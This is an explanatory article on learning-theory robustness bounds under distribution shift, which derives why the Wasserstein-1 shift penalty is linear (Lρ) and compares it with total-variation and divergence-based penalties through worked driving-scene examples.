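# Robustness bounds under distribution shift: why the penalty grows linearly with the size of the shift

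## The bound and the ideas it uses

Robustness bounds under distribution shift are theorems of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a system trained on a sample will do on new cases. They give an upper limit on a learned system's average loss when the cases it is used on follow a different probability distribution from its training data. Most guarantees in machine learning require the two distributions to be the same, but a robustness bound requires only that they lie within a stated distance of each other. The limit rises with that distance, and in the simplest bound it rises linearly.

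Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, study controllers trained in one environment, typically a simulator, and then run in the real world. Their numerical test uses a standard toy model of a body with a position and a velocity. Over ten time steps, random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.02 knock the body off course, and the loss of a run combines how far the body strayed with how hard the controller pushed. They fitted one controller with an ordinary guarantee, which assumes that the distribution of the disturbances stays the same, and another with a guarantee that allows for shift. Then they moved the mean of the disturbances. The guarantee that allows for shift held, but the ordinary one was false at every training set size they tried, because the controller's actual loss was higher than the guarantee stated.

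The same mismatch occurs well outside control. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, list medical imaging and the vision systems of self-driving cars among the fields where it can badly degrade performance. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible when the shift is arbitrary and the training sample is the only information about it. To make a useful promise about a system before release, an engineer therefore needs a limit on how far the data may shift and a limit on how sharply the system's loss can change in response.

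### Loss, risk and the candidate models

A case z is one item the system has to deal with. For a classifier, it is an input with its correct label, and for the controller above, it is one sequence of disturbances. The loss ℓ(h, z) measures how badly model h did on case z. Losses here run from 0, for a perfect result, to 1, for the worst possible one.

The risk of a model h is its average loss over a distribution of cases. If P is the training distribution, the risk of h under P is the expected value of ℓ(h, z) when z is drawn from P. A developer normally cannot compute this risk because P is unknown, but can compute the empirical error, which is the average loss on a sample of n cases drawn independently from P.

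If a model is fixed before anyone sees the data, its empirical error equals its risk on average. This no longer holds after training, because training searches a set of candidates, the hypothesis class H, for a model that does well on the same sample used to estimate the risk. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the search to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. Any single poor archer will probably miss, but with enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's eye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, the empirical error of a model chosen from many candidates may be low by luck, and the complexity term in the bound accounts for this.

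The simplest version of the bound assumes that H is finite and writes |H| for the number of models in it. Only finitely many models fit in a fixed amount of computer memory, so the assumption is realistic. But |H| is a crude measure of the opportunity for a model to do well by luck. Seldin points out that the richness of the set matters more than the number of models, since similar models tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

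Some training samples are unrepresentative, and no calculation on the sample alone can rule that out. The bound therefore includes a failure probability δ. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence level, over the draw of the training sample. At δ = 0.05, the bound fails for at most one training sample in twenty. This probability does not measure how likely the data distribution is to change after release.

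### Distance between cases and between distributions

Sensitivity only makes sense relative to some distance d(z, z′) between cases. The loss of a model is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of cases,

|ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h, z′)| ≤ L · d(z, z′).

With L = 0.5, two cases that lie one unit apart can differ in loss by at most half a point.

The distance is a modelling choice, and it has to cover labels as well as inputs. In *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, Lee and Raginsky (2017) take the distance between two inputs and add 1 if the labels differ, so two copies of a picture with different labels are one unit apart. They then work out L for the hinge loss, a common training loss that is zero when a classifier is right by a large enough margin and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. L is the larger of twice the largest score the classifier can output and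 the Lipschitz constant of the score itself. If inputs vary continuously, a plain count of errors has no finite L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as an input crosses the classifier's decision boundary.

The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁(P, Q), measures the size of a shift between two distributions, P and Q. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture the distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan, or coupling, lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. W₁ is the smallest average distance the sand travels, over all plans that reshape P into Q.

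Suppose that driving scenes come in just two kinds, clear and foggy, and that the two kinds lie one unit apart. In training, 90% of scenes are clear and 10% foggy; in use, 70% are clear and 30% foggy. To get from the first distribution to the second, 0.2 of the total probability has to move one unit, from clear to foggy, so W₁ = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Because W₁ is an average distance, it can be the same for a slight change to every scene and a drastic change to a few. If a thin haze moves every scene by 0.2 units in the same direction, W₁ is again 0.2. It is also 0.2 if one scene in fifty moves ten units in that direction and the rest don't move.

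The robust risk of a model is the highest risk it can have under any distribution Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Here ρ is the shift radius, and these distributions form a ball around P, often called an "ambiguity set".

Risk and robust risk can rank models in opposite orders. Lee and Raginsky give an example, adjusted here so that losses range from 0 to 1. Training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while cases in use may lie anywhere from 0 to 2. A dull model has a loss of 0.1 everywhere. A brittle model has a loss of 0 below the point 1 and a loss of 1 from there on. Ordinary training always picks the brittle model because its empirical error is zero. With a shift radius of only 0.02, the worst shift takes the fifth of the cases that lie between 0.8 and 1 and moves them all to 1. These cases move 0.1 on average, so the average movement over all cases is 0.02, which equals the radius. The brittle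 model now fails on a fifth of all cases, so its robust risk is 0.2, while the dull model's is 0.1. The brittle model's loss also jumps at 1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, and a bound that needs one does not apply to it.

### The three-term bound

Take n independent training cases from P, losses between 0 and 1, and a finite class H that the developer fixed before looking at the sample. Suppose that the loss of every model in H is Lipschitz with constant L. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

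**robust risk of h ≤ empirical error of h + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ) + Lρ**

The empirical error measures the model's mistakes on its training sample. The complexity term accounts for the gap between that sample and the training distribution, including the luck in choosing one model out of many. The shift penalty, Lρ, bounds how much a shift of size ρ can add to the average loss. The proof combines an argument from optimal transport, which gives the shift penalty, with one from probability theory, which gives the complexity term.

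Because the inequality holds simultaneously for every model in H, the developer can look at the data, train in any way, pick any model from H, and still use the bound for it. The bound does not require empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training method of choosing the model with the lowest empirical error.

The ball in the bound is centred on P, the true training distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to minimise its worst risk over a ball of distributions, usually centres the ball on the training sample, because the trainer has only the sample. A radius around the sample and a radius around P are different quantities, even when papers use ρ for both.

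The theorem takes the shift radius ρ as an input and contains no method for finding it. If the system is used where the data lie further than ρ from P, the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

### A running example

Suppose a vision system processes the driving scenes, with the following values. The Lipschitz constant and the shift radius are assumptions for this example, and in a real system they are much harder to find than the other four.

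| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Empirical error | 0.05 |
| Number of candidate models in H | 1,000,000 |
| Training cases, n | 10,000 |
| Failure probability, δ | 0.05 |
| Lipschitz constant, L | 0.5 |
| Shift radius, ρ | 0.2 |

For the complexity term, the natural logarithm of a million is 13.82 and the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 3.00. Their sum before rounding is 16.81. Dividing by 2n, which is 20,000, gives 0.00084, and the square root of that is 0.029. The shift penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The bound is therefore

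0.05 + 0.029 + 0.10 = 0.179.

With 95% confidence over the random draw of the sample, the system's average loss is at most 0.179 under every distribution within 0.2 of the training distribution. For example, a change from 10% fog to 30% fog is a shift of exactly 0.2. More than half of the 0.179 comes from the shift penalty, even though the shift in this example only changes how common each familiar kind of scene is.

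The constants in the complexity term can differ slightly between textbooks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has ln(2|H|) in place of ln|H| because it bounds the estimation error in both directions, while an upper bound on risk needs only one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) divides by n where the formula above divides by 2n, which gives a valid but looser bound. The dependence on n and ln|H| is the same in all three versions.

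### What "capability" means here

In this setting, capability means low risk on the training distribution. In the running example, the empirical error and the complexity term together bound that risk by 0.079, and the remaining 0.10 is the allowance for shift. This sense of capability is much narrower than the everyday one, in which a capable AI system can do many difficult things, so even a thermostat controller can be highly capable here.

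No standard theorem is called the "capability-risk trade-off bound". The three-term inequality is a sum, so if a developer lowers the empirical error and L stays the same, the upper bound on robust risk falls. A trade-off appears only when the changes that lower the error also make the loss more sensitive, which depends on the models and the task.

### Where the form comes from

The three-term form combines results from learning theory and optimal transport. The complexity term relies on Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality about how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. The shift penalty relies on a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein about W₁. Kuhn and colleagues state the general consequence that, over a Wasserstein-1 ball, the worst expected loss is at most the expected loss at the centre plus the Lipschitz constant times the radius.

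Several published theorems combine these terms, with variations. The closest match is the main theorem of Herceg and Antunes, whose bound has an empirical risk, a complexity term and a Lipschitz constant times ρ. It applies to a controller drawn at random from a trained distribution. The complexity term measures how far training has moved that distribution from one chosen in advance, so H need not be finite. The theorem also allows unbounded losses and a different Lipschitz constant for each controller.

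Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, work with a finite set of candidates and use Hoeffding's inequality, but they measure shift by a cost comparable to squared distance, so their radius appears under a square root. Both of their allowances also appear twice, because they compare the chosen decision with the best one available under the new distribution. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison for ordinary training. Their bound includes L times the Wasserstein-1 distance, a statistical error, and a term for the difference between the lowest losses achievable in the old and new environments. Numbers from these theorems are not interchangeable with the 0.179 above, which bounds the loss itself, not how it compares with the best alternative.

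The bound uses ideas from optimal transport, which dates to 1781, when Gaspard Monge posed the problem of moving earth at the lowest cost. Leonid Kantorovich gave the problem its modern form in 1939 while working on production planning. Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They date the first use of optimal transport to define the set of possible distributions to a 2007 paper on investment portfolios by Pflug and Wozabal. Learning theory took up the idea about a decade later. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018), Gao and Kleywegt found a simpler equivalent formula for the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball, which Lee and Raginsky then used to prove risk bounds for learning. Lee and Raginsky's paper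 also includes the step that adds Lρ to the ordinary excess risk. Research on domain adaptation, which trains a model on one source of data for use on another, produced similar bounds in those years. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) credits Redko and co-workers (2017) and Shen and co-workers (2018) with bounds that add a Wasserstein term to the risk on the source data.

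## Deriving the linear term for shift

We can derive the shift penalty Lρ by considering how probability moves from one place to another, assuming only a Lipschitz loss and a limit on the Wasserstein-1 distance. The derivation doesn't use a training sample, and it holds for any model, however the developer found it.

### The coupling proof

Let h be a fixed model, P the training distribution, and Q any distribution with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Let R(P) and R(Q) be the risk of h under P and Q. A transport plan, or coupling, is a rule for drawing pairs of cases (z, z′) in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. Each pair represents moving some probability from z to z′.

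1. Take any plan. Over its pairs, ℓ(h, z) averages R(P) and ℓ(h, z′) averages R(Q). The difference ℓ(h, z′) − ℓ(h, z) therefore averages R(Q) − R(P).
2. The loss is Lipschitz, so for every single pair this difference is at most L · d(z, z′).
3. Average both sides over the pairs. R(Q) − R(P) is at most L times the average distance that the plan moves probability.
4. The left-hand side, R(Q) − R(P), is the same for every plan, so the inequality holds for the cheapest one too. The average distance under that plan is W₁(P, Q) by definition, which gives

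**R(Q) ≤ R(P) + L · W₁(P, Q) ≤ R(P) + Lρ.**

This argument applies to every Q in the ball, so the robust risk of h is also at most R(P) + Lρ. It assumes that some plan attains the minimum transport cost, which isn't true in every space. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, avoid this assumption by taking a plan whose cost is within ε of the minimum and letting ε shrink to zero.

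Suppose the vision system in the driving example has a loss of 0.02 on every clear scene and 0.32 on every foggy one. Its risk is 0.05 with 10% fog and 0.11 with 30% fog. The optimal transport plan turns a fifth of all scenes from clear to foggy, which raises the loss on each of them by 0.30, so the risk rises by 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The bound allows a larger rise of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, because L = 0.5 permits the loss to differ by up to 0.50 between scenes one unit apart.

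Step 4 matters because a plan can move more probability than necessary. Another valid plan turns 30% of scenes from clear to foggy and 10% from foggy to clear. It ends at the same mixture but moves 0.4 of the probability, so step 3 gives a looser limit of 0.20 on the rise in risk.

The proof does not require losses between 0 and 1, a convex loss, or a particular kind of data. It also works with P and Q exchanged, so a shift of size ρ can lower the risk by at most Lρ.

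The proof needs slightly less than a Lipschitz loss. One case in every pair occurs under P, so L only has to limit the change in loss between such a case and any other. Chu and colleagues use this for balls centred on a training sample, where one case in each pair is always a training case. They study the loss t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t), with t proportional to the case z. Its slope grows without limit as t approaches zero, so no finite L works for all pairs of cases. But if t = z/2 and the only training case is z = 0.5, the loss never changes by more than about 1.12 per unit of distance from that case, and the proof works with that value as L.

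### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

The theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives the same inequality in one line. It states that

**W₁(P, Q) = the largest possible value of (average of f under Q) − (average of f under P),**

where f ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. ("Largest" includes a value that the functions approach without reaching.)

This is a case of duality, in which a minimisation problem and a maximisation problem have the same optimal value. Suppose a builder has sand piled in the shape P and needs it in the shape Q, and carrying a unit of sand costs one pound per unit of distance. The builder's minimisation problem is to find the cheapest way to carry it. Now suppose a haulier offers to buy the sand where it lies and sell it back where the builder needs it, at prices f(z) that depend on the place z. The builder will agree only if the price difference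 between any two places never exceeds the cost of carrying a unit of sand between them, so f must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The haulier's maximisation problem is to choose the prices that bring in the most money under this constraint.

The haulier can never earn more than the builder's lowest cost, because the builder could do the carrying instead. The coupling proof with L = 1 establishes this half of the theorem. The harder half is that, with well-chosen prices, the haulier can earn that full cost or come arbitrarily close to it. Kuhn and colleagues derive it from a more general duality with separate price lists for buying and selling, and show that one list is enough when the cost of transport is a distance.

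If the loss is L-Lipschitz, dividing it by L gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the average of such a function can rise by at most W₁(P, Q) when the distribution shifts from P to Q. Multiplying by L gives R(Q) − R(P) ≤ L · W₁(P, Q).

The harder half also shows that the penalty L · W₁ cannot be made smaller in general. In the driving example, the best prices are 0 for a clear scene and 1 for a foggy one, which earn 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, exactly the Wasserstein distance. Multiplying these prices by L = 0.5 gives a loss of 0 on clear scenes and 0.5 on foggy ones. A system with those losses has a risk of 0.05 with 10% fog and 0.15 with 30%, an increase equal to the full penalty of 0.10. An engineer who knows only the original risk, L and the distance between the two distributions therefore cannot guarantee a tighter bound than the linear one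 here. A tighter bound would require more information about the loss, such as the figures of 0.02 and 0.32 above.

### When the bound is exact for a given loss

The duality argument fixes two distributions and finds the loss function whose expected value rises most from one to the other. A developer usually knows the loss function but not the shift. The shape of that loss function determines whether any shift in the ball can raise its expected value by the full Lρ.

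Suppose the loss is zero up to z = 1 and then rises by 0.5 per unit without limit. All training cases lie at z = 0, so R(P) = 0, and the shift radius is 0.2. Moving every case by 0.2 does no harm, because the loss there is still zero. Moving a few cases a long way and leaving the rest in place does much more harm. If a share q of the cases moves a distance 0.2/q, the average movement is still 0.2.

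| Share of cases moved | Distance each one moves | Loss of a moved case | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 99.5 | 0.0995 |

The risk approaches Lρ = 0.10 but never reaches it. Each moved case travels its first unit on the flat part of the loss, so it adds 0.5 less loss than it otherwise would. The risk therefore falls short of Lρ by 0.5q, which goes to zero as q shrinks.

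Kuhn and colleagues prove the general result that if the loss is convex and Lipschitz, and cases can lie anywhere in ordinary d-dimensional space, then the robust risk is exactly R(P) + Lρ for every radius ρ. Their proof uses the same construction, moving a share q of the probability a distance ρ/q in the direction of steepest climb. Over a long enough distance in that direction, a convex loss climbs at an average rate arbitrarily close to L. As in the table, usually no single distribution attains the robust risk, but a sequence of increasingly rare and extreme changes approaches it.

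This result covers several training losses, but it cannot cover the losses in the three-term bound, which take values between 0 and 1. A convex function on all of d-dimensional space that never exceeds 1 must be constant, because if it increased in any direction, convexity would force it to keep increasing in that direction without limit.

Chu and colleagues give two conditions that a bounded loss can meet. First, the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance from any training case. Second, every training case has other cases at least ρ away where the loss has risen at an average rate arbitrarily close to L. Moving a share ρ/D of each training case's probability to such a case, at distance D, gives a nearly worst distribution. The average movement is ρ, and the risk rises by close to (ρ/D) × LD = Lρ. The share is at most 1 because D is at least ρ.

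They illustrate the conditions with the hard sigmoid, which is 0 up to a point, rises linearly to 1 and then stays there. In one dimension, let the rise run from z = −1 to z = 1, so L = 0.5. The table shows the robust risk for two placements of the training cases, alongside the line R(P) + 0.5ρ.

| Shift radius ρ | Training cases at 0: robust risk | Straight line | Training cases at −3: robust risk | Straight line |
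|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With the training cases at 0, halfway up the slope, the bound is exact until the robust risk reaches 1. If the training cases are at −3 instead, the bound is twice the robust risk even for small shifts. A case at −3 has to move four units to reach a loss of 1, two of them across the flat part, so the loss rises by an average of only 0.25 per unit. The worst shift of size 0.2 moves one case in twenty to z = 1. Replacing the global constant of 0.5 with 0.25 makes the bound exact up to a radius of 4.

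Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, state two further conditions for equality. The first, for unbounded spaces, is that the loss's average rate of climb from some starting case approaches L as the distance goes to infinity. The convex losses above meet this condition. The second, meant for bounded spaces, is that the loss climbs from some starting case z₀ at an average rate of L over at least some fixed distance, and that P puts positive probability in every neighbourhood of z₀.

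The condition for bounded spaces needs a limit on the radius, but as stated it has none. For example, if the loss is again the hard sigmoid, cases are restricted to between −1 and 1, and all training cases are at 0, then the condition holds with z₀ = 0, since the loss rises at the full rate of 0.5 all the way to z = 1. Yet the robust risk cannot exceed 1, while the straight line exceeds 1 as soon as ρ does. Any Lipschitz loss on a bounded space is bounded above, so equality must fail at a large enough radius unless the loss is constant. The condition does guarantee that the robust risk starts out with slope L, because for a small enough radius, the probability near z₀ is enough to supply the whole shift, and moving it raises the risk at a rate close to L.

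Liu and colleagues contrast the robust risk over a Wasserstein-1 ball with adversarial risk, in which an opponent can change each input slightly. Adversarial risk depends mainly on how the loss behaves close to each input. The robust risk depends on the loss where it is steepest, even if that is far from most of the data, because the ball allows a few cases to move a very long way. For a vision system, the worst shift in the ball may leave almost every scene untouched and change a handful beyond recognition. Whether such a shift is plausible depends on the system's surroundings. Other distances that limit long moves give different curves.

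### An example in which ordinary training suffers the full penalty

The worst cases so far are distributions an adversary might pick. Li and colleagues give an example where ordinary training incurs the full linear penalty under a very simple shift. The developer chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss on a case z is |1 − xz|. All training cases have z = 1. Since x is at most 1, the loss changes by at most one unit per unit of z, so L = 1.

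Ordinary training picks x = 1, the only choice with zero training loss. Suppose that in use all cases lie at z = 1 + s, for some positive s. The Wasserstein distance between the training and new distributions is then s, and the loss is |1 − (1 + s)| = s. Choosing x = 1/(1 + s) would have given zero loss on the new distribution, so the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond the lowest that any allowed choice could achieve there, is also s. For example, if s = 0.2, the trained choice has a loss of 0.2, while x ≈ 0.833 would have had zero loss.

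The excess loss depends on the direction of the shift. If the cases move down to z = 0.8, the trained choice again has a loss of 0.2, but now so does the best choice, because making xz equal to 1 would take x = 1.25, which is not allowed. The excess loss is therefore zero. The bound on the loss itself is exact in both directions, but only the upward shift produces excess loss.

These two cases follow from an identity that Li and colleagues prove for every new distribution Q on the allowed range of z. The excess loss of x = 1 equals L · W₁(P, Q) plus the lowest achievable risk under P minus the lowest achievable risk under Q. With the trained choice x = 1, the loss on a case is |1 − z|, its distance from the training point. Because all of P sits at that point, the only transport plan moves everything from there, so the average loss under Q equals W₁(P, Q), the size of the shift. The lowest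 risk under P is zero here, so subtracting the lowest risk under Q from this average gives the excess loss.

The example satisfies the ordinary assumptions, so no general theorem about ordinary training can replace L · W₁ with a smaller multiple of the distance. But the example is extreme, because every departure from the training data raises the loss at the maximum rate. In the driving example with losses of 0.02 and 0.32, the actual rise was 60% of what the bound allows, and a shift towards clearer weather would have lowered the risk.

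### Why the robust risk is concave in the radius

V(ρ) is the robust risk of a fixed model at radius ρ. It never falls as ρ grows, because a larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one. It is also concave, so each further unit of radius adds no more to the robust risk than the unit before. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves concavity by mixing distributions, without assuming a Lipschitz loss.

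Take two radii, ρ₀ and ρ₁, and a number t between 0 and 1. Choose Q₀ within ρ₀ of P with a risk as close to V(ρ₀) as you like, and choose Q₁ for ρ₁ in the same way. Now form the mixture that draws a case from Q₁ with probability t and from Q₀ otherwise. To transport P to this mixture, follow the plan for Q₁ with probability t and the plan for Q₀ the rest of the time. The average movement is then at most (1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁, so the mixture lies in the ball of that radius. Its risk is the same weighted average of the two risks. Hence

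**V((1 − t)ρ₀ + tρ₁) ≥ (1 − t)V(ρ₀) + tV(ρ₁),**

which is the definition of concavity.

In the special case ρ₀ = 0, if a large shift can do harm, a smaller one can do at least a proportionate share of it. Suppose that some shift of size 0.4 raises a system's risk by 0.10. Applying the same shift to a random half of the cases gives a shift of size at most 0.2 that raises the risk by 0.05. The robust risk therefore can never stay flat at first and then rise sharply. This is true only of the worst case over the whole ball. A particular kind of shift, such as a haze that thickens evenly over every scene, may do no harm at first and a great deal later. In the first table of this section, moving all cases together is harmless until they pass z = 1, but the robust risk rises in a straight line from the beginning.

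The robust risk equals the linear bound R(P) + Lρ at ρ = 0 and, by the coupling proof, never rises above it. Because the robust risk is concave in ρ, once it drops below the bound, the gap grows at least in proportion to the radius ρ. For example, a bound that is too high by 0.05 at ρ = 0.2 will be too high by at least 0.10 at ρ = 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the curve itself. For every positive radius, and under a technical condition on measurability,

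**V(ρ) = the minimum, over λ ≥ 0, of λρ + the average under P of the maximum over z′ of [ℓ(h, z′) − λ · d(z, z′)].**

Here λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each case z, an imaginary adversary chooses the point z′ that maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance from z. When λ = L, moving a case never increases its loss by more than the penalty, so every case stays where it is and the formula gives R(P) + Lρ. When λ = 0, there is no penalty, so every case moves to wherever the loss is greatest and the formula gives the largest possible loss. Each λ in between gives another straight line in ρ, and the robust risk at a given radius is the value of the lowest line there. For the hard sigmoid with training cases at −3, the lowest line has λ = 0.25 up to ρ = 4 and λ = 0 after that.

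The linear bound is therefore useful only up to a certain radius. In the running example, the risk on the training distribution is at most 0.079 and L = 0.5, so the bound reaches 1 at a radius of about 1.84. No loss can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information beyond that radius. It may also be far too high at much smaller radii. If driving scenes come in only two kinds, clear and foggy, the largest possible shift from 10% fog is to 100% fog, at a distance of 0.9. For a system with a loss of 0 on clear scenes and 0.5 on foggy ones, the robust risk reaches 0.5 at that distance and stays there for every larger radius, while the linear bound keeps rising and reaches 1 at ρ = 1.9.

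Without a Lipschitz loss, the curve is still concave, but it may rise too steeply at the start for any line to bound it. This happens with the brittle model from the previous section, whose loss jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 1. Because its training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, pushing the share m closest to the jump over the edge requires an average movement of m²/2. The robust risk is therefore √(2ρ), up to a radius of 0.5, and cutting the radius to a quarter only halves the risk. Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme example, in which all training cases lie at 0 and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. Moving every case any distance raises the loss to 1 on all of them, so the robust risk jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the radius is positive.

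### Why the amount of data does not appear

The coupling proof compares two distributions, P and Q, and neither depends on the number of training cases. A larger sample from P gives a developer more information about P, but it doesn't bring P closer to Q or make the loss of a given model less steep. In the example from Li and colleagues, a single training case at z = 1 leads to x = 1, and a billion more cases at the same point would lead to the same choice and the same loss of s after the shift.

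The number of cases can still affect the shift penalty indirectly. Training on a larger sample may produce a model whose loss has a higher or lower Lipschitz constant. Collecting data from the place where the system will be used changes the training distribution and may reduce its distance to Q. If the ball is centred on the sample instead of on P, its radius must also cover the distance between the sample and P, which shrinks as the sample grows.

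The shift inequality also involves no failure probability, because no step in its proof relies on a random sample. It holds for every model with a Lipschitz constant of at most L and every Q in the ball. All the statistical uncertainty in the three-term bound comes from estimating R(P).

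## Choosing a measure of shift, and how it changes the curve

The shift penalty is linear because the bound measures shift by the Wasserstein-1 distance. Suppose the share of foggy scenes rises from 10% to 10% plus s, and each foggy scene adds a fixed amount of loss. The risk then rises in proportion to s. The Wasserstein-1 distance is s, so a plot of risk against distance is a straight line. The chi-squared divergence, another common measure of shift, is s²/0.09 for the same change. Risk plotted against this divergence follows a square-root curve, which is steep at first and then flattens.

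The measure also determines which changes count as large. The table below gives the size of three changes to the driving scenes. In the first, fog goes from 10% to 30%. In the second, a thin haze absent from training moves every scene by 0.2 units. In the third, snowy scenes, also absent from training, replace one scene in a hundred, and each lies ten units from the scene it replaces.

| Change | Wasserstein-1 | Wasserstein-2 | Largest single move | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler |
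|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fog | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Thin haze everywhere | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | infinite |
| Rare snow | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.01 | infinite |

Of the three changes, snow is the smallest when measured by total variation and the largest when measured by Wasserstein-2. A radius therefore means little unless the engineer specifies the measure and which changes the radius must cover.

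### Total variation

The total variation distance is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q, however far it moves. It equals the Wasserstein-1 distance when any two different cases lie exactly one unit apart. With that distance, the Lipschitz constant of a loss is simply its range, the highest value minus the lowest. The coupling proof then gives

**R(Q) ≤ R(P) + (range of the loss) × (total variation distance).**

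This penalty is linear too. The vision system's losses are 0.02 and 0.32, a range of 0.30, so the penalty for the move to 30% fog is 0.06, which equals the actual rise. An engineer who knows only that losses lie between 0 and 1 has to allow for a rise of 0.20.

Total variation suits shifts in which a small share of cases can change into anything, for example when a sensor occasionally fails. It doesn't require a distance between cases or a limit on how sharply the loss changes. But it treats a slightly hazy scene as entirely new, so the haze in the table has the maximum distance of 1 and the bound is not useful for it.

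### Divergences and the variance of the loss

Divergences compare how likely each case is under the two distributions. Let w(z) be the probability of case z under Q divided by its probability under P. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under P. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln w under Q.

The penalty for chi-squared takes two steps to derive. Because w − 1 averages to zero under P, the rise in risk R(Q) − R(P) equals the average under P of (w − 1) × (loss − R(P)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. If the divergence is at most r and V is the variance of the loss under P, then

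**R(Q) ≤ R(P) + √(rV).**

Kuhn and colleagues prove this for every radius r, without requiring a bounded loss. For the move to 30% fog, the chi-squared divergence is 0.444 and the variance of the loss is 0.0081, so the bound is √0.0036 = 0.06. The bound is exact again, and this time the engineer needed only the variance, which they can estimate from a training sample.

Other smooth divergences behave like a multiple of chi-squared when the shift is small. For a bounded loss, Kuhn and colleagues show that the robust risk at radius r is R(P) plus a term proportional to √r, with an error that shrinks faster than √r. For KL, that term is √(2rV). Total variation falls outside this result because its formula has a kink at w = 1, where the two distributions agree.

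For a loss with variance 0.04 and a KL radius of 0.02, the penalty is about √(2 × 0.02 × 0.04) = 0.04. Quadrupling the radius to 0.08 only doubles the penalty to 0.08, whereas a linear penalty would rise to 0.16. Similarly, cutting the radius from 0.02 to 0.005 only halves the penalty, and at a radius of 0.0002 the penalty per unit of divergence is ten times as large as at 0.02.

The square-root term for KL is an approximation, and the true increase in average loss can be higher. In the fog example, the KL divergence is 0.154 and the term is 0.050, below the actual rise of 0.06. The error is largest when the variance comes from rare, severe failures. If a system has a loss of 1 on 4.2% of cases and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.04, but the worst shift within a KL budget of 0.02 raises average loss by 0.046, and the worst within 0.08 raises it by 0.101. An engineer who needs a guarantee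 can use Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(r/2) for a KL budget of r. For losses between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.02, average loss can then rise by at most 0.10, whatever the variance.

Training against a small divergence ball therefore works much like adding a penalty for variable losses. Kuhn and colleagues point out that when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the worst-case risk over a ball is convex too, whereas minimising a mean plus a variance can still be intractable.

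All these divergence balls contain only distributions that reweight cases already possible under P. If snow has zero probability in training, no distribution in the ball contains snow, however large the radius. Likewise, a system with no errors under P has zero loss variance, so its penalty is zero. Divergence balls can include a different mix of customers, road types or weather only if training covered every kind, whereas Wasserstein and total variation balls also admit new kinds of case. A divergence ball around the training sample is narrower still, because it contains only reweightings of the sampled cases.

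### Rare errors and the Cressie–Read results

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) works out how many training cases are needed for robustness to reweighting when the loss is a plain count of errors. For each order k above 1, the divergence is (the average of wᵏ under P, minus 1), divided by k(k − 1). At k = 2 it is half the chi-squared divergence, and as k approaches 1 it becomes KL. At higher orders, the divergence increases more when the probability of a rare event is multiplied by a large factor.

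For error counts, the robust risk depends on a model only through its ordinary error rate p. To see why, take any reweighting and replace w by its average over the model's errors, and separately by its average over the cases it gets right. The total probability of error stays the same, and because the divergence is convex in w, it does not increase. So some worst reweighting multiplies the probability of every error by the same factor. At k = 2, the worst error rate is

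**p + √(2rp(1 − p))**

until p reaches 1/(1 + 2r), and 1 from there on. With r = 0.02, it takes these values:

| Ordinary error rate | Worst error rate after reweighting | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.73% | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.21% | 21 |

A lower ordinary error never leads to a higher robust error. So when the loss only counts errors, ordinary training already minimises the worst-case error on the sample, and distributionally robust optimisation cannot reduce it further.

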